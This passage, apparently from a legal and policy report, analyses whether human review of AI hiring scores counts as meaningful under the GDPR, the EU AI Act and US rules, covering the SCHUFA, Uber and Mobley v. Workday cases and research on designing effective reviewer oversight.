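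The ICO is unlikely to abandon its view that human involvement must be meaningful, because that word is now in the statute and the regulator has held a similar view for years. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records its earlier advice that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system. If reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show they had genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions might count as solely automated. Under this approach, an employer that punishes overrides may weaken its own legal position, even if its policy gives reviewers full authority.

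### When the score itself is the decision

The GDPR does not define meaningful involvement. The Article 29 Working Party warns that employers cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, although the word "solely" in that article could be read to mean that one click by an employee is enough. Its example is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. It also expects the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, which a recruiter who sees only names and scores cannot do.

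In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered whether Article 22 applies to a company that produces scores for others to use. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, but it cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in general terms. It argued that it only produced the score and that its clients made the decisions. If that was right, Article 22 didn't apply to SCHUFA. The lender might also avoid the article by pointing to an employee who had signed the refusal, and even if it didn't, it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

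The Court rejected this argument. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result to establish, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Treating the score as only preparation would have left a gap in people's protection, because the organisation that understood the calculation would not have had to explain it to them.

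The ruling could plausibly apply to some vendors of ranking tools. If a pymetrics client rejected nearly everyone who scored below the vendor's 0.5 threshold, the score would work much like SCHUFA's, because the client would be drawing on it to decide whether to enter an employment contract. The Court's concern about explanations applies too, since a recruiter who bought the tool may not know how it produced a score of 0.48.

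There are good arguments against extending the ruling that far. The Court was asked about credit agencies and limited its answer to them. SCHUFA also keeps its own records on people and is responsible for that data as a controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process it. A hiring vendor often acts as a processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions. The employer is then responsible for the scoring as well as the rejection, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. A vendor that reuses applicants' results for several clients, as pymetrics did, has a weaker claim to be a processor, but its status would depend on the contracts and on how it used the data.

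A vendor may also be unable to tell whether its score counts as an automated decision, and therefore what its own obligations are, without knowing how its clients use the score. One client might read every application while another using the same tool rejects everyone marked red. Under the SCHUFA test, a score of 0.48 could be an automated decision at the second company but not at the first. Even within one company, the answer could differ between the graduate at rank 150, whose application someone reads, and the graduate at rank 6,000.

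"Draws strongly" is also a different test from "no meaningful human involvement", although the two will often give the same result. A recruiter might read an application carefully, know the tool's error rate, and still give the score most of the weight. She would be meaningfully involved while also drawing strongly on the score. The Court did not need to settle such a case because it was dealing with lenders that almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

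### What Uber had to prove

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at the work of human reviewers in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged this as automated dismissal. Uber replied that its software had flagged the cases but that employees in a specialist risk team had investigated them before deciding. A lower court accepted that account in 2021. The appeal court reversed this because Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was more than symbolic or made a real difference to the outcome.

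The case was about dismissal, where a company has one person's record and an accusation to examine. Most hiring rejections involve no accusation, and often nobody examines the application. In one respect, that makes the ruling harder for employers to escape. Uber lost even though it claimed that someone had looked into each driver's case, and an employer that rejects 8,800 applicants in bulk could not honestly claim that.

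Applicants are much less likely than drivers to bring such a case. The drivers knew they had lost their income and that Uber suspected fraud, and they had organisations helping them, whereas the graduate has only her rejection email. The Dutch court put the burden of proving human involvement on the company, but that helps her only if she first suspects there was none. Dutch rulings don't bind courts in other countries, although those courts may find the reasoning persuasive.

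### Spain's warning and the 2027 enforcement action

Regulators can act before an applicant becomes suspicious. On 23 September 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced that it had sent a warning to a company that planned to use an AI tool in recruitment and internal promotion. The tool would analyse CVs, assign scores and, where appropriate, prioritise candidates, according to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026). The company had told its staff about the tool but apparently had not yet started using it.

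The company defended the tool as many employers would. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it said that this was a support tool, that a human would always make the final decision, and that the tool did not analyse sensitive characteristics and underwent periodic audits. This did not satisfy the AEPD. Europa Press' *La AEPD avisa que el uso de la IA en el análisis* reports the agency's position that the person deciding must be able to assess the score critically and reach their own decision, without automatically adopting the tool's result. Whether Article 22 applied would depend on how the tool worked in practice and how much the person intervened.

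A warning is a preventive measure, and the AEPD did not find that the company had broken the law. On 7 October, it followed the warning with guidance on algorithmic systems in the workplace, which addresses most of the company's assurances. Under the guidance, an employer should design human oversight that it can demonstrate before using a tool. It must document its audits so that others can verify them, and check for variables that stand in for sensitive characteristics. A Spanish subsidiary remains responsible for a tool even if its parent company developed it.

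The AEPD's wording still leaves a possible loophole for ranked lists. It requires a reviewer who is *able* to assess the score critically and depart from it, and a well-trained recruiter with full authority has that ability for all 10,000 applicants, including those she never considers. But the AEPD also insists that she not simply adopt the tool's result, which should close the loophole, because rejecting an applicant without reading the application simply adopts that result. Pire (2026), an employment lawyer, writes in the November article *«Lo decidió el sistema» ya no es una respuesta* that if the person merely signs what the machine proposes, the decision remains automated in practice.

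Since 5 October 2026, Spain has also required employers to tell each employee in writing about algorithmic decision-making systems. This duty covers only employees, so it does little for rejected applicants, who have to rely on the GDPR. Employee representatives have a separate right to information about algorithms that affect access to employment, so they may know more about a hiring tool than the applicants it ranks.

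On 11 November the European Data Protection Board, the successor to the Article 29 Working Party, chose automated decision-making in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. It said the action would focus on candidate screening tools and on two rights, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. The EU's national authorities, which the Board brings together, join voluntarily and will launch the action during 2027. Privacy Track wrote on 3 December that the authorities had not yet published a common method, and that participants might gather facts, open investigations or follow up existing ones. Employers in some countries may therefore face much closer scrutiny than those in others. The ICO is not a member of the Board, so the action won't cover decisions made under British law.

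The right of access could be the more useful of the two for the graduate, since it lets her ask an employer whether it made an automated decision about her and how. The Court of Justice has held that people must be able to understand which of their data a system used and how that data affected the result. As Pire notes, neither a mathematical formula nor a generic description is enough. To answer properly, an employer would first have to find out whether anyone had considered her application. If it gave her a detailed explanation of the score but wrongly said that a recruiter had made the decision, she would have little reason to exercise her rights under Article 22.

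### The AI Act's duties to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems largely according to the risk of their intended use. It lists recruitment systems as high-risk, including those that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates. The company that develops such a system is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people should be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of it. A warning on the dashboard might help meet that requirement.

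Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works. The employer must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty to inform applies whether or not a person really makes the final decision, so an employer cannot avoid it by calling the tool decision support.

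A provider might instead argue that its tool isn't high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

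A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits one of the four descriptions, as ranking candidates for a recruiter seems to fit "preparatory work". The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated processing of personal data to analyse or predict someone's performance at work, as a fit score does. A tool that scores or ranks applicants by suitability therefore almost certainly could not qualify for the exemption, though software that only converts CVs into a standard format still could.

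The EU has postponed these high-risk duties for recruitment and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027, as Pire and *AI wybiera kandydatów do pracy*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, report. The Act's ban on systems that recognise emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Until the high-risk duties take effect, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main European test of human involvement in hiring.

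Even after that date, Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will mostly concern whether effective oversight is possible, while the GDPR test concerns whether a person was meaningfully involved in a particular decision. Suppose the company in the ICO's example buys a tool with clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and an override button. It trains its recruiters, gives them authority to reject any recommendation, and sets aside 100 hours for review. They read 1,200 applications carefully and reject the other 8,800 unread. The company could argue that it has met its oversight duties under the AI Act because capable people had everything they needed to oversee the tool, but it would still have made 8,800 solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

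A regulator might not accept the first half of that argument. Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to people's fundamental rights, and it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Recruiters who have time for only 12% of the applications arguably can't do that. Article 26 also requires the employer to give them the necessary support, which could reasonably include time. But neither article sets a minimum share of applications to read or requires a person to consider each applicant before rejecting her.

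The AI Act and the GDPR also cover different tools. A spreadsheet that multiplies three test results by fixed weights probably isn't an AI system under the AI Act, because people defined all its rules and it infers nothing. Its score can still lead to a solely automated decision under the GDPR. An employer that replaced its AI ranking with a simple formula might therefore escape the AI Act's oversight duties, but would still need someone to consider the applicants at the bottom of the list.

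## How American law treats the human in the process

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, so an American employer can generally let software reject an applicant without anyone reading her application. Some city and state rules cover a tool only if it replaces or outweighs human discretion, so an employer that can point to a real human decision avoids them. In discrimination cases, however, a court asks which applicants a practice excluded and whether the employer can justify it, and a recruiter's name on the rejection is no defence.

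### New York City's narrow definition

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers a computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool that does badly. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

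The phrase "substantially assist" could have covered almost any fit score that a recruiter looks at. The city's rules narrowed it to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a person's judgement.

If a company gives the fit score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between the CV and the written answers, the law covers its tool. If the company instead weights all three equally, the score no longer outweighs the others, and the company can argue that the law doesn't apply. An employer with no formula has an easier argument, since it can say that its recruiters use the score as one factor among several.

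That may be a fair description of the 1,200 applications its recruiters read. For the other 8,800, the score was the only thing anyone considered, which seems to fit the first of the three situations exactly. But the employer initially decides whether its tool is covered, and it will probably base that decision on its policy rather than on what happened to the applicant ranked 6,000th.

### What employers published

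For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit summaries and notices that the law requires. They found audit summaries from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Not all of the 95% necessarily broke the law. Some employers presumably used no such tool, and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to put the tool outside the definition. The absence of a notice doesn't reveal whether an employer is complying, because one that ignored the law would look the same from outside. The study calls this "null compliance".

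The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department.

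Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because an applicant who never received a notice may not suspect that the employer used an automated tool and so wouldn't know to complain.

### Human involvement in California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025 and gave businesses already using it until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions, including hiring, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An earlier draft would also have covered tools that played a key part in a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision.

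Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

This is close to the European tests of meaningful involvement, and much more demanding than New York's. A recruiter who rejects unread applications in bulk has not analysed anything, so on a natural reading the rules cover those rejections.

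A covered business must tell applicants about the technology beforehand and answer their requests for information about how it was used on them. It must usually also let people opt out, but in hiring it can refuse if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many employers will claim this exception for fit scores, so an applicant may learn that software rejected her application unread and still have no right to have a person read it.

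Colorado went further in its 2024 AI Act, which covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions such as hiring. This included systems that helped to make the decision and could alter the outcome, so a ranking tool could be covered even if a recruiter was involved. The Act also let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 while businesses and the governor pressed for changes. The 2024 definition and the start date may have changed since, so employers in Colorado would need to check the current text.

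### Disparate impact and the four-fifths comparison

American discrimination law recognises two kinds of claim. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral excludes one group much more than another, whether or not anyone intended it.

A common first check for disparate impact is the four-fifths comparison, from federal guidelines of 1978:

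impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Suppose that 6,000 of the company's 10,000 applicants are men and 4,000 are women, and that the top 1,200 contains 840 men and 360 women. The men's selection rate is 14% and the women's is 9%, which gives a ratio of 0.64. If the recruiters then read all 1,200 applications with perfect fairness and interview a quarter of each group, they invite 210 men and 90 women, and the ratio is still 0.64.

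The comparison is a rule of thumb. With few applicants, one or two decisions can move the ratio above or below 0.8, so courts also look at statistical significance. Even when the ratio is low, an employer can defend a practice under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, sex and other characteristics, by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can respond that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that would have excluded fewer of them.

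In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result did not excuse a written test that Black candidates for promotion failed more often. Connecticut later promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates, but the Court reasoned that those who failed the test never got to compete. A cut-off in a ranked list can exclude people in the same way, so an employer may not be able to defend a skewed ranking by showing that its recruiters later made up for it.

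### State employment rules and federal retreat

California's employment rules, separate from its privacy rules, took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making", so an employer can't avoid the law by calling its tool decision support. Employers must also keep the system's data for four years, so a rejected applicant who sues may be able to obtain the scores. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can count in the case.

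Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a substitute for a protected characteristic. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI. An older Illinois law depends instead on the human role, requiring demographic reporting from employers that rely *solely* on AI analysis of a video interview to decide whom to meet in person. An employer can avoid the requirement by having someone watch the videos. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

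The federal government has moved the other way. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC had also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact from hiring software. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that, under an internal memo, the agency would close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

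The order did not repeal Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the experts themselves. In the one well-known federal settlement over hiring software, reached in 2023, the EEOC alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, a much cruder practice than skewing a ranking.

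### How Mobley v. Workday began

The most important private case is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform from 2017 and was rejected for all of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday was not offering Mobley a job, so he had to show why employment law applied to it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, and in July 2024 Lin let that claim proceed. According to Proskauer's summary of the ruling, she held that he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday's tools their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them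 to interview. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting him before its change of direction.

Lin also considered an employer that used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone above a cut-off. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable as the employer's agent, because the employer would have chosen the criterion and the software would only have applied it. The employer would still be liable for discrimination, and iTutorGroup faced a similar accusation. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did more than the spreadsheet by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

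The distinction is harder to apply to a modern fit score because the employer and the vendor's model can both contribute to the ranking. The employer may choose the job requirements and switch the tool on, while the model determines what counts as evidence of those requirements in a CV.

### The age-claim collective

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), dated 16 May, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join his age claim. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant counts as denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened her application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result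 or Workday automatically rejected her.

Workday objected that nobody could belong to the collective because Workday does not recommend applicants. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin replied that an applicant with a "low" result could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software could not reject the applicant without the employer taking part. She left open whether "good" or "fair" would count too, and told the parties to discuss it.

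Workday also argued that employers used its tools in different ways and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin did not think these differences prevented a collective action at such an early stage. Whether the system disadvantages people over 40 is a question common to all of them, and the answer doesn't depend on how much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant could seek an order to stop the practice without proving that she would have got the job, although her qualifications could matter if she wanted damages.

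That reasoning helps low-ranked applicants. An applicant ranked 6,000th usually can't show that a reader would have hired her, but she may be able to show that the ranking put her group at a disadvantage. She would still have to prove the disadvantage and its cause. The court accepted plausible allegations at this stage and planned to examine the evidence later.

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period, and warned of hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. By October 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the case.

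### The rulings of 2026 and the request for class status

In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so the same claim could fail in Chicago or Atlanta. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

On 22 June Lin let claims under California law proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that the law should not protect applicants who lived and sought work outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct on an employer's behalf. Workday's liability therefore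 need not depend on its customers' liability.

She also allowed a disability claim alleging that the tools could infer illness from signs such as medical leave. But she dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

In September the plaintiffs asked for class status on claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive (Hoff, 2026). People have to sign up to join the existing age collective, whereas a class action could include everyone who fits the class definition, potentially millions of applicants.

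The request relied heavily on statistics. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a Duane Morris podcast by lawyers who defend employers, describes the plaintiffs' expert evidence as showing disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. Numbers that large practically rule out chance, but they don't measure the size of the gap. If two groups of 1.6 million applicants each had rejection rates of 50% and 51%, the difference would also be about 18 standard deviations, yet the ratio of their selection rates would be 0.98. The plaintiffs would also need to show that Workday's tools caused the gap, rather than the employers' own choices or differences between the applicants.

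No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far have decided which claims can proceed and whom the plaintiffs can notify. Lin is due to hear arguments about the class and the collective on 9 March 2027.

### Workday's reply

Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson told HR Dive that the company's "AI recruiting tools don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". Workday also says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products to confirm they don't harm protected groups.

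Workday developed its argument in two court filings on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns Candidate Skills Match and two other features. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built the three features with different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It argues that because recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

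Workday's strongest argument may be its claim that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 plaintiffs. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) also reports the company's claim that most customers never used Candidate Skills Match. If both claims are correct, many people who joined the age collective may not belong in it.

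The claim about full control is less convincing as a general description. A customer can have full control of its settings and still reject thousands of people over a score nobody checked. Mobley's complaint also quotes Workday's website, which advertised faster hiring through "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". If customers do make every decision, that mainly helps Workday, because a customer would be responsible for rejections that had an unlawful disparate impact, however little attention its recruiters had paid.

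### Evidence of who decided

Mobley began to suspect that software was involved when he received a rejection at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend. The plaintiffs now argue that the timing of many rejections suggests automation, because they arrived soon after the application or in the evening, overnight or on weekends.

The speed of a rejection is better evidence of whether a person read the application than the time of day it was sent. If a rejection arrives five minutes after someone submits a long application, probably nobody read the application, although a knockout question could have triggered the rejection as easily as a score. An email at 1:30 a.m. may only mean that the system sent a recruiter's afternoon decisions overnight. Ordinary timing also proves little, because a recruiter might reject 8,800 unread applications with one click on a Tuesday morning, three weeks after the deadline.

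Score records would help more. At the 2025 hearing, Workday confirmed that, with a customer's consent, it can identify an individual applicant's Candidate Skills Match result. With enough records, an expert could compare these results with the hiring outcomes. If an employer interviewed some "low" applicants and rejected many "strong" ones, its recruiters were probably using other information. If it rejected every "low" applicant, its recruiters may have followed the score, or read the applications and agreed with it.

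Workday can see which customers enabled its AI features, and if a company had them all switched off, they could not have ranked or rejected its applicants. By Workday's account, the plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, and describe the same rejection or silence from both. This comparison is useful but weak, because most applications fail whether or not an employer uses the tool. A tool could halve someone's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, and she would still get mostly rejections from both groups of employers. A fair test would compare interview rates for similar applicants and jobs.

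How an employer configures the tool also matters. A threshold that automatically moves "low" applicants to a reject folder would be strong evidence that the software decided. A score displayed beside each name would leave that question open, so the plaintiffs would need the employer's records of whether anyone opened an application before rejecting it.

Workday says that the data from discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, contains no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could serve as a rough substitute. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing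 And Applicant Data*. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously while the plaintiffs can't inspect those tests.

### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, say there have been few lawsuits over hiring software, possibly because many applicants don't know that employers use it. In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software, in a California state court. They claim that Eightfold produced secret reports about them, so they don't have to prove discrimination.

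The plaintiffs suing Eightfold rely on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. The federal Act covers more than credit. A company can be a consumer reporting agency if it assembles or evaluates information about people and supplies reports on their character or personal characteristics for employment decisions. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from outside sources and scores their likely success in a job from 0 to 5. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided.

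The source of the data may matter. If Eightfold only analyses a CV that the applicant gave the employer, it can argue that it supplies software rather than a report. If it adds information from elsewhere, it looks more like a background-checking company.

If the Act applies, an employer must tell the applicant about the report and get her written permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting her based "in whole or in part" on the report, the employer must give her a copy. She can dispute mistakes with the company that produced it. A recruiter who read the whole application and gave the score only a little weight would still have to send the copy.

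## How to design review that reaches low-ranked applicants

British and European regulators expect reviewers to be free to depart from a tool's score. If a reviewer's judgement is worse than the tool's, that freedom will make hiring worse, and an employer could reasonably ask why it should pay for the review.

### When managers overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found some support for this objection at 15 firms recruiting for low-skilled service work, comparable to data entry or call-centre jobs. Half the workers left within 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training, so they badly wanted people who would stay. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality that rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. They encouraged managers to use the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred. With the test, new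 hires stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then measured how often each manager hired against the colours:

exception rate = order violations ÷ the most order violations possible

For each applicant a manager hires, every better-rated applicant she doesn't hire counts as one order violation. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She hired the yellow over four better-rated greens, which makes four violations. The most she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds over the other eight applicants, so her exception rate is 4 out of 16, or 25%. The average in the study was 22%.

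Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with about 6% less time in the job, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. Some managers passed over green and yellow applicants for reds, then hired them in a later month. These greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and the yellows roughly 12% longer. Hoffman and colleagues also had hourly output data for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive.

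The firms' records didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. They warn that managers may know more than a test does in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The test's developer had matched its questions to people's later performance at work, so an employer whose tool predicts only past hiring decisions can't assume that overruling it would do the same harm.

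The study provides little evidence about applicants whose applications nobody read, because its data on exceptions come from people managers chose to hire. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. This implies averages of roughly 120, 108 and 90 days. With gaps that small, many rejected red applicants would probably have stayed longer than a typical green one, but the data don't show which ones, and the managers apparently couldn't tell either.

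In these firms, making an exception meant hiring the applicant. If a recruiter instead advances a low-ranked applicant to an interview by mistake, the employer loses the time spent on that interview but learns more about the applicant. An employer could therefore give recruiters wide discretion over which applications to read and whom to interview, and less over whom to hire.

### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

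In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policy documents and argues that most research contradicts their assumption that people can catch an algorithm's errors. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool seem safe to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors from the leaders who chose it to the staff who operate it.

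One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. Employers who describe a fit score as decision support face the same problem. If the score affects who gets an interview, the employer needs evidence that it predicts something relevant to the job, even if its recruiters are conscientious.

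The ICO and Spain's AEPD look at what reviewers do in practice and don't accept token review. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it presented human oversight as one safeguard among several, so a reviewer doesn't replace testing the tool. But the legal tests don't cover whether a reviewer's changes are improvements, which is Green's main concern.

Green would require a government agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and then to obtain public approval. A private employer has no equivalent of public approval, but it could still write the justification and gather the evidence. For instance, it could run a trial to see whether recruiters who are shown the tool's scores make better choices than recruiters who aren't.

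### Four conditions for effective review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person's oversight is effective only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A recruiter with a ranked list of 10,000 applicants can easily lack all four when it comes to the people near the bottom.

Causal power means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference. An override button gives her this power only if pressing it can change the applicant's outcome. If every interview slot is filled by the time she finds a good applicant at number 6,000, or the system has already sent the rejection, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".

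Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. When a recruiter never opens an applicant's file, she has only a name and a score, which isn't enough to tell whether the score is wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest that explanations of the output could help. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and the recruiter won't see an explanation inside a file she doesn't open. Sterz and colleagues also suggest using a second tool to pick out applicants whose assessment was obviously fair, so that a person can concentrate on the rest. That would save time, but nobody would read the files of the applicants the second tool cleared.

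To have self-control, the recruiter must be able to choose a course of action and keep her attention on it. Reading low-ranked applications is monotonous. In the earlier example, only 400 of the 8,800 unread applicants were suitable, or one in 22, so a recruiter could read for an hour and a half without finding a suitable applicant.

Fitting intentions are the hardest to secure, because a recruiter's job is to fill vacancies. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates but also correct unfairness, which may mean inviting people who look less suitable. An employer can reduce this conflict by making a different person responsible for finding wrongly rejected applicants and judging her on how well she searches. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't prevent ill will, but that reviewers are more likely to have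 the right intentions if the work is motivating and satisfying.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. By that standard, a recruiter isn't responsible for thousands of rejections she knew nothing about, even if her name is on the emails. Much of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided that 100 hours of reading was enough.

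### Reading before the score appears

The simplest change to the review itself is to hide the tool's score until the recruiter has rated the application, so that the score can't anchor her initial rating. Once she saves that rating, the system shows her the score, and she can revise her rating if she gives a reason.

Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think through a case for themselves partly countered anchoring, although people liked the system less. Green also considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision. Neither tested this on recruiters. If recording a rating takes 15 seconds, recording ratings for 1,200 applications adds five hours.

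The employer must also shuffle the list, because an application's position reveals its approximate score. Even then, a recruiter who knows she was given the top 1,200 applications will expect them to be good. If the tool rates applicants better than she does, she may also stick to her own worse rating. Most importantly, hiding the score improves only how she reads the files she opens.

### Score bands and lotteries

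An exact rank suggests more precision than most tools have. Privacy International's identical applications, for example, got noticeably different scores on one platform.

An employer can group applicants into bands at least as wide as the tool's random variation and shuffle the order within each band. Suppose recruiters can read 1,200 applications, the top bands contain 900 people, and the next band contains 1,500. The recruiters read all 900 and draw 300 of the 1,500 by lottery, so each person in that band has a 20% chance of being read. If the recruiters followed exact ranks, they would read the top 300 in that band and none of the other 1,200.

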